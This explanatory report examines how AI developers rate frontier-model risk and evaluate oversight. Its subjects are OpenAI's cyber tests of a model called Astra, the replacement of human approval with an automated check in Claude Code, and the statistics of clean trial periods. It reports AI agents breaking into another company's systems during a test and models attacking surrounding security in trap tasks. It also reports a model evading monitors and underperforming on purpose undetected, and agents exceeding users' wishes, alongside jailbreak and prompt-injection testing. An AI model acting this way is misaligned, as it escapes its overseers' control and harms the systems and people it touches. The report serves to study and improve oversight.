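The expert-led tests are closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product, and standard tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

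Irregular, an outside security company, got a less alarming result. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's summary doesn't explain how Irregular's targets differed from the browser and operating system in OpenAI's own tests. The results might differ because of the targets, or because of the time and computing power each tester allowed. OpenAI's experts let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once.

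The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. The published tests show a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol and success against two hardened products, a browser and an operating system. Inferring "many" from two products is reasonable because both are among the best-protected software in wide use, but another reviewer could conclude from the same evidence only that they "cannot rule out" Critical capability.

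### Who gets the restricted abilities

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations that do defensive security work, were to get access next. Members must verify their identity and turn on extra account security.

Customers can do much more with Astra under Daybreak Blue than under standard access. Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks used to test a company's defences. Even Daybreak Blue has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of unrestricted attack requests.

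Restricting access only works if the standard version can't easily be tricked into giving the same help. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI's attack programs wrote these prompts to beat earlier models. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It also hired four private firms to attack the model together with its other safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company reports that it has added countermeasures.

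The second danger is that Astra could do harm without anyone asking it to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cyber test. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. A week after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

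OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitor may also flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. If the refund shop reached Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop, and a customer might not get paid.

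### Ability, or the risk that remains

OpenAI makes two separate judgements about a model like Astra. A "Critical" rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, regardless of its safeguards. The second judgement concerns residual risk. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not estimate how much risk remains.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie stronger safeguards to abilities named in advance. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and defines them by the harm a model could do if nobody added safeguards. They are therefore closer to measures of inherent risk than of residual risk.

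Anthropic also rates its models' overall misalignment risk, the risk that a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These ratings aren't comparable to OpenAI's Critical rating, which measures capability. A model could have Critical cyber ability and still have a low misalignment risk if it behaves well and its safeguards work.

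The change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret without the reasons behind it. The newer model might be more capable of doing harm or more inclined to, the safeguards might cover less of what it does, or the developer might be less sure. These explanations call for different responses. A company that uses the model could reduce its permissions if the model had become more capable, but that wouldn't make up for poor evidence about how the model behaves. Anyone who relies on the label, including an outside reviewer who endorses it, should ask which of these changed.

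A one-word risk rating can be inadequate for a model like Astra. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks with Astra, the model drew roughly half as many of the more serious misbehaviour flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control over its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Anyone choosing an overall label has to weigh the reduced risk from better behaviour against the added risk from weaker monitoring, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the result.

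A rating of ability also misses increases in autonomy. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An always-on agent has more chances to do harm than one that only answers requests, but the model's cyber rating would be Critical either way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a process that could catch such changes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. Each review covers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

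### Rating a model before the proof is in

"Cannot rule out" and "treated as High" are precautionary ratings, because the developer adds safeguards before it knows whether the model has reached the capability threshold. OpenAI has taken the same approach to models that don't exist yet, writing in a post on cyber resilience that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

There is a good argument for doing this. Under the framework, some harms may need strong safeguards even though they have never happened, so there may be no record of incidents to wait for. Gathering proof can also be dangerous. To find out whether Astra could break into hardened systems, OpenAI had to let it try, and the July break-in had started in this kind of test. The rating of 7 August put stricter controls in place 25 days before the final designation, when some of the riskiest tests may still have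 been ahead. If Astra had turned out to be weaker, OpenAI would have lost some research time, but waiting for proof could have led to much greater harm.

The drawback is that the same label can then stand for very different findings. Astra alone has five combinations of finding and treatment:

| Question | What OpenAI found | How it treated Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in cyber, 7 August | Strong early results, tests still running | Stricter internal controls |
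| Critical in cyber, 1 September | Reached, in OpenAI's judgement | Critical, with restricted access |
| High in biology | Three of four tests above threshold, two of them possibly saturated | High, as a precaution |
| Critical in biology | None of four tests above threshold | Not Critical |
| High in AI self-improvement | Below threshold | Not High |

"High in biology" could mean either that Astra can help a novice make a weapon or that OpenAI no longer has a test hard enough to rule this out. This makes progress difficult to track, because a model can get the same rating as a much less dangerous predecessor. For example, OpenAI treats the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in both biology and cyber, but the label doesn't show how far either is from Astra in biology. If a developer treats every new model as High, the label becomes as uninformative as ARC's high tier.

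OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess High cyber ability because models had become too good at them. A perfect score on ExploitBench likewise can't show how far Astra's ability exceeds what the test measures.

Better tests would help, but they wouldn't remove the need for judgement. OpenAI notes in the system card that test results are a lower bound on ability, since a longer run or better tools might bring out more. Failing a test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, so testing alone can never strictly rule out that the model has reached a threshold. In practice, OpenAI does rule thresholds out when scores are low enough. It decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because the model fell short on four tests of biological design and prediction. Astra came closest on predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold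 of 0.600.

OpenAI calls the thresholds for these four tests preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them. It also found that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing, at least when testers tell it to. The preliminary thresholds and the possibility of undetected underperformance make "not Critical" a weaker claim than it sounds, though they don't show that the biology rating is wrong. OpenAI also doesn't explain how close to a threshold a score would have to be before it changed the rating to "cannot rule out".

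A developer could keep the benefits of precaution and avoid most of the confusion by publishing the finding and the treatment separately, as in the table. The label "Treated as High; tests saturated" is only slightly longer than "High", and the next reviewer would also learn from it that a harder test is needed.

### Who checks the developer

OpenAI writes the thresholds, picks the tests and indicative scores, decides whether a model has crossed a line, and judges its own safeguards. It can also change the rules. In April 2025, it reduced its Preparedness Framework to two levels and removed persuasion, leaving that risk to its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet the criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argued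 that this doesn't excuse the developer. The first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. After the change, no score on a persuasion test could trigger the framework's safeguards.

Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the new text did not specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical models and gave no details of the tests. The Astra card addresses much of the second complaint by describing the tests at length. The first complaint proved important when a model reached Critical, because OpenAI set out what the safeguards had to prevent in the same post in which it judged them sufficient.

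The framework assigns oversight of these decisions to a committee of OpenAI's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, writes that this committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release, and regards the July break-in as the most significant test of the arrangement so far. OpenAI's November description of its process states that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that the board committee may oversee them, which leaves open whether they do so every time.

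OpenAI brought in outside testers and published a result that didn't fit its own conclusion. It gave Astra a more serious rating than Irregular's tests alone would support, which one wouldn't expect from a company trying to play down a danger. It also delayed parts of Astra's development. But a developer has different incentives when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. It can still release a model rated Critical if it decides they are, so that judgement most needs an outside check. OpenAI's full case that its safeguards are sufficient is in an internal report, and the public has only a summary. OpenAI withholds the rest partly because it could help attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish the report, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a trusted reviewer.

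Laws have started to require some disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks. In August, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

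By December, OpenAI was arguing that companies should not set these thresholds alone. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for thresholds shared across the industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Shared thresholds would address the complaint that each company picks its own, and would also protect cautious companies from falling behind careless ones.

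The proposal depends on a common measure of ability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity doesn't saturate the way an exam does, but a model's skill at predicting text gives little direct evidence of whether it can break into a bank. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

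## Comparing the new arrangement with the one it replaces

A company can't determine from a capability rating whether giving its agent more autonomy will do more harm than the arrangement it replaces. The answer can change depending on which arrangement the company uses as the baseline.

The company whose coding agents run 5 million commands a year, about 50 of them harmful, is considering replacing its engineers' approval with an automated check that would stop 44 of the 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many the engineers stop now.

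| What the engineers do now | Harmful commands that get through now | With the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every prompt and stop 45 of 50 | 5 | 6 | 1 more |
| Click "approve" out of habit and stop 7 of 50 | 43 | 6 | 37 fewer |
| Let everything run without approval | 50 | 6 | 44 fewer |

The check is equally good in all three rows. A reviewer who assumes that the engineers read every prompt will call the change a slight increase in risk, while one who has seen them approve prompts without reading them may call it a large reduction. It is also a mistake to use no comparator at all, because six harmful commands a year may sound unacceptable to a reviewer who doesn't know that careful approval lets through five.

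### Claude Code's move to automated approval

Claude Code used to require users' approval for most commands and file changes. During 2026, Anthropic moved that job to a second model, in an arrangement called auto mode. The second model reviews the agent's actions before they run, allows those it judges safe and blocks the risky ones.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview for customers on the Team plan, who could turn it on |
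| 10 July | Generally available in Claude Code |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on those plans |
| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

Anthropic changed what it compared auto mode with. The March announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), presented it as a safer alternative to a setting that skips all permission checks. By 7 August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) was comparing it with "an average user clicking through prompts".

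Anthropic needed this second comparison because a default, unlike the preview, also applies to people who approve each command by hand and have never touched the setting. Customers who turned on the preview had chosen fewer interruptions, and some might otherwise have skipped the checks.

The November change widened the group again. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the product's documentation in late August and again on 12 November, and found that auto mode had become the default on all plans, not just some. However, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law, and administrators anywhere can turn auto mode off.

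### Approval fatigue

The case for auto mode rests on approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts closely after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from the time of the preview, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, while the August post gives the figure as 97%.

These percentages are weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve about 97%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. That suggests they read some of what they are shown. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, not because she thinks it is unsafe.

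Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents on how they approved seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. The sample wasn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits, but they have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

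Fatigue should also grow with experience, and some evidence suggests it does. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their experience. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

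A reviewer who approves more and comments less may be tired, or may have learned that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation but didn't measure whether the code improved, so they can't rule out that the extra trust was deserved. They also studied finished code, which a reviewer can spend hours on, whereas a permission prompt interrupts someone in the middle of other work.

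Prompts can fail even when people read them, because an alert engineer can still learn little from a prompt that only names a script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

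### A dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The August study avoids the problem with approval rates by using commands for which approval was always wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command didn't run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

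| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, luck can't explain the difference. If sampling error were the only source of error, the testers' true rate would be between about 12% and 16%, and the check's would be between about 87% and 91%.

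The table also covers an arrangement that Anthropic didn't propose, in which a command runs only if both the user and the check allow it. This arrangement would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. So keeping the prompts as a second safeguard would add very little protection if users behaved like these testers.

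Real users may read prompts more carefully than the testers, who were paid to complete sessions and had no stake in the code, because a real user's own database could be at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people are during ordinary work. The study doesn't show which effect is larger. Even if real users stopped three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half as many as the check stopped.

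People also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of the planted commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session also explains only a small part of the gap between people and the check, since even testers near the start missed about 83%. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or found the commands hard to judge.

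For the same reason, the study can't show whether 14% of people read every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. If a minority reads every prompt, replacing prompts with the check by default might leave those users less protected, even though the average user gains. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. This finding concerns autonomy rather than attention, but it is a reason to doubt that an "average user" can represent everyone.

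A fair comparison must also count false alarms, since a check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this study. Anthropic published no false-alarm figure for the August study, but it reported in the earlier engineering account that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its own employees. If the same rate applied to all 5 million commands in the example, the check would wrongly block 20,000 a year, or about two a week for each of the 200 engineers. That is probably tolerable and far less work than approving hundreds of prompts, because a blocked agent can usually try another way.

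### What happened in real sessions

Real sessions avoid the artificial setting of the tester study. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

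Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged under each arrangement. The lower share under auto mode therefore doesn't prove that it cut serious harm by more than half. Suppose that 100,000 sessions ran under each arrangement and that 63 did serious harm in both cases. If the systems caught all the harmful sessions and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. The bias could equally run the other way and hide a larger benefit, and Anthropic doesn't publish the counts needed to find out.

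Users also chose their own mode. When Anthropic launched the preview, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent has little of value to destroy. Anyone who followed that advice would have had fewer serious accidents with either kind of approval. People may also have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without stopping, so an auto mode session may contain more actions, and therefore more chances to do harm, than a manual one. This probably counts against auto mode when sessions are compared, so a rate per thousand actions would be fairer than a rate per session.

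Anthropic could use the August switch to get better evidence. On a known date, new sessions on some plans changed mode unless the user objected, while other plans stayed the same. Anthropic could compare serious harm per thousand actions before and after that date on both sets of plans, counting all sessions rather than only flagged ones. Users' choice of mode would then affect the comparison much less, because most users would have kept the default.

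### A test that left out human approval

The third result concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 such scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

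If the attempts were all independent, zero successes in 720 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4% at 95% confidence. If the ten tries at each scenario tend to end the same way, only the 72 scenarios count as separate tests, and the upper bound rises to about 4%.

A bigger problem with using this result to justify the switch is that nobody approved actions by hand in the test. The baseline was the same agent with its permission checks turned off, and even then attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, the check had little room to improve the result.

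The test was more informative about a rival product, OpenAI's Codex coding tool. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's own automated review. Automated review can evidently make a large difference when the underlying model is more vulnerable to attack. The Codex results don't help a Claude Code user decide whether to give up manual approval. They would matter to a customer choosing between the two products, although OpenAI had already released a new version of its review by the time Anthropic published them.

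### The earlier miss rate of 17%

Anthropic's earlier engineering account was more cautious. The check missed nine of 52 dangerous actions (17%) from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true miss rate could plausibly be between roughly 8% and 30%.

| What the check had to catch | Number of cases | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
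| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside the company, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in the tester study, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into recorded coding work, August | Not published | 7% |

The check may have improved between March and August. On the artificial attacks in the last row, which came from the safety company Apollo Research, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The first and third rows are not enough to show an improvement, because they cover different kinds of action. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, but many of the real actions were dangerous only because the user hadn't meant to authorise them, which is harder to judge. The August figure of 11% is also within the March figure's range. An independent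 preprint that tested the check on deliberately ambiguous requests found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had.

The 52 real cases have their own bias. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. They also can't be used to estimate how often people catch such actions, because the cases were selected partly on whether an employee had refused the action.

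Anthropic wrote at the time that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It called auto mode a substantial improvement over no checks, but "arguably a regression" from careful approval of every action. At that rate, between 8 and 9 of the example company's 50 harmful commands would get through each year, and at the top of the range, 15 would. Both figures are far lower than the 43 that get through with habitual clicking, but higher than the 5 in the top row of the first table. That 5 is an assumption, and none of Anthropic's studies measured how many dangerous commands a careful reviewer stops.

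### Could people do the job better?

The new arrangement can also be compared with an improved version of the existing one. If a company finds its engineers clicking through prompts out of habit, it could improve the prompts instead of removing them, and the automated check should then have to outperform the improved prompts.

Showing users fewer prompts would be one improvement. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of such designs, cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But the testers missed most planted commands even early in their sessions, so fewer prompts probably wouldn't be enough. The review also describes agents that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which might suit users who reject 39% of plans but only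 3% of individual prompts. However, a plan can't list every command, so someone or something still has to catch bad ones while the agent works.

Giving reviewers better information may help more. In an experiment with approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen showed the relevant history. Most of the improvement came from showing the history. A summary of what the action would lead to was associated with even fewer unsafe approvals and faster decisions, though with wide uncertainty.

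The same paper warns that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and that an interface hasn't succeeded if it blocks unsafe actions by making people reject everything. It also predicts that habit will become the main danger when unsafe actions are rare, as they normally are with a coding agent. If one command in 100,000 is harmful, an engineer who reviews 100 each workday will see a harmful one about every four years, and she must still be paying attention to catch it.

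Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that warnings probably wouldn't keep her alert. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness clearly hadn't made this group careful, though this doesn't mean that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look.

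### What the evidence justified

The August evidence was good enough to justify replacing habitual clicking. Most of the support comes from the tester study, because it compared the check with people on the same commands and its result would hold despite a large error in either direction. The flagged sessions also support the change but could hardly have justified it alone.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies and has a commercial interest in the results. For example, it reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise adopters submit about 25% more code changes, a figure that also helps it sell the product. Some of the work had protections against bias. The vendor recorded the testers' choices, and Trajectory Labs kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic. Anthropic also published the 17% figure, which critics could use against it. But it chose the comparators itself.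 An outside group that repeated the tester study with engineers working on their own projects would add more than another internal test.

The evidence didn't justify replacing careful review of high-stakes changes. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when those actions change important production systems, but the default doesn't enforce this. A user who had always read every prompt had no reason to save manual approval as a preference, because it was already the default, so the August switch moved them to auto mode. They got a notice and could switch back.

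The advice also assumes that people are more careful when the stakes are high. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. These developers reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. A company that keeps manual approval for its most dangerous systems should therefore check that its reviewers read the prompts. It could copy the tester study and occasionally show them a harmless imitation of a dangerous command. If reviewers stop nine in ten of these commands, there is a good case for keeping the approval step, but if they stop only one in ten, it provides little protection.

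A rating form would probably have shown this change as increasing risk when it reduced it. On the ARC form, moving from a person who approves every action to an agent that acts while a person can intervene raises the autonomy score from 1 to 2. The form has no place to record that the person stopped one in seven dangerous commands. Its users could add that rate to the description of the comparator, alongside the rate for whatever replaces the person.

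Extending the default to other Claude apps in October required separate evidence. Anthropic noted when it announced the extension that all the published figures were for Claude Code. Users of the other apps may be approving a message or a document change rather than a shell command, and they may read those prompts more carefully because they understand them better. The check may also be better or worse at judging such actions. Either difference could change the comparison, so a reviewer at a company that uses those apps would need to know how many bad actions its own staff stop before deciding that the check is safer.

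## How much a clean trial period proves

A company that knows how many bad actions its reviewers stop also needs to know how many its agent produces. It can usually find out through a trial period, a limited run to gather evidence for a decision. The online shop, for example, could have its refund agent prepare payments for six more weeks while employees approve each one. At 2,000 refunds a week, the trial would cover 12,000. If nobody sees a wrong payment, the error rate is probably low, but the shop needs to know how low.

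### The limit after zero failures

Let p be the chance that a refund is wrong, and assume that errors are independent. The chance that n refunds in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark design for agents that work on computer networks, uses the rule to set sample sizes. To claim that an agent does damage in under 1% of runs, its testers need a few hundred clean runs in each condition.

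| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first row comes from *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026), which warns about the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. The 25.9% means that ten trials are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails about a quarter of the time. It isn't the chance that the eleventh action fails, which would be 1 in 12, or about 8%, if every failure rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand.

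The refund agent's 12,000 clean refunds put its error rate below about 1 in 4,000. After the step-up it would pay about 78,000 small refunds a year without approval, so the shop should expect at most 20 wrong payments, worth about $600. Strictly, only refunds below $50 should count, because the agent will keep asking about the rest. The trial had 9,000 of these, which raises the limit to 1 in 3,000. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same principle in a method for deciding which AI answers an organisation can release without review. It estimates each candidate rule's error rate only from the answers that rule would release.

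A clean trial proves less when errors are not independent. If the agent mishandles every order paid for with a gift card, that one fault produces hundreds of errors or none, depending on whether such orders come up during the trial. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the number of clean runs in their formula as a minimum.

A reported failure rate of zero also means little without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't even establish that there were no failures. No failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, while no failures in 2,000 runs is compatible with a rate no higher than 0.15%.

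If a trial requires a perfect record, an agent that meets the target can still fail. Suppose the shop wants to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 and demands 3,000 clean refunds. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 is three times better than required but has only a 37% chance of passing. The shop could instead plan a trial of about 4,750 refunds and allow one error, which would support the same claim. If one of the 12,000 payments had been wrong, the limit would have been about 1 in 2,500, still good enough for small refunds.

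### Errors that nobody noticed

The formula uses the number of errors that occurred, but the shop only knows how many its employees noticed. Suppose they notice 13.6% of wrong refunds, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. A clean trial limits the rate of noticed errors to 1 in 4,000, so the rate of all errors could be as high as 1 in 4,000 divided by 0.136, or about 1 in 540. As many as 22 wrong refunds could have gone out unnoticed during the trial. The yearly figure rises from 20 wrong refunds to about 140, which would cost about $4,300.

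12,000 refunds checked this badly give about as much evidence as 1,630 checked perfectly. The shop would learn more by drawing 3,000 refunds at random and having someone compare each with the order, the delivery record and the customer's message. If that person would catch every error and found none, the shop could put the error rate below 1 in 1,000.

The 13.6% comes from coding, and a wrong refund may be easier to spot than a dangerous command. But other studies have also found low detection rates. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and a team of AI agents ran three experiments, and the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. Other agents were also looking for errors and may have found some first, so these figures probably understate what the person could have caught alone. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people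 agent-written code with defects that don't show up when someone reruns the supplied example. Participants resolved 27.8% of these tasks in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

Asking reviewers whether they are confident in the agent wouldn't fix the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who missed an agent's errors were much more confident that it had worked correctly.

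Some "approved" actions may have had no reviewer. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A company that counts clean commands from a trial period should first remove those that ran under such a rule.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors. The shop could add 50 wrong refunds to the approval queue over the six weeks, block their payment even if an employee approves them, and count how many the employees reject. Anthropic's tester study was this kind of experiment.

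If employees catch 40 of the 50, their estimated detection rate is 80%, and the limit on the agent's error rate becomes 1 in 3,200. Fifty is a small sample, so the true detection rate could be as low as about 68%, which would raise the limit to 1 in 2,700. That figure combines two 95% limits, so the shop can claim only about 90% confidence in it. If employees caught only 7 of the 50, the shop's clean record would prove very little.

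The result depends on which errors the shop plants. Employees can spot a $4,000 refund on a $40 order from the amounts alone, but to catch a $40 refund for an item the customer never returned, they have to open the delivery record. The shop should plant the kinds of mistake it has seen or has reason to fear, and report detection separately for each kind, because an average would make a team that catches only the easy errors look competent.

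Planted errors also change how people work. An employee who knows that one refund a day contains a planted error will probably read more carefully, so a shop that plants errors for a fortnight can't keep using that fortnight's detection rate after it stops. This is a reason to keep planting a few errors permanently, since the extra attention is useful in itself. However, employees who learn to recognise the planted errors may get good at catching those while still missing real ones.

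### Rules for promoting an agent

Some designs turn a trial record directly into a decision about autonomy. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose one in which an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. It moves from isolated drafts to drafts that a person approves, and then to acting alone. The software divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates a correction rate for each window, meaning the share of outputs that a person had to correct. An agent qualifies for the next level when it meets these conditions:

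- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
- If the company has a validated automatic scorer, enough of the outputs pass it.
- A person has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

Weber and Taneja let whoever uses the rule choose the window size and the ceiling. Suppose the shop chooses windows of 50 refunds and a ceiling of 5%, and employees correct 5, 4, 3 and 2 refunds in four successive windows. The correction rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, which is below the ceiling, so the agent qualifies if a manager agrees.

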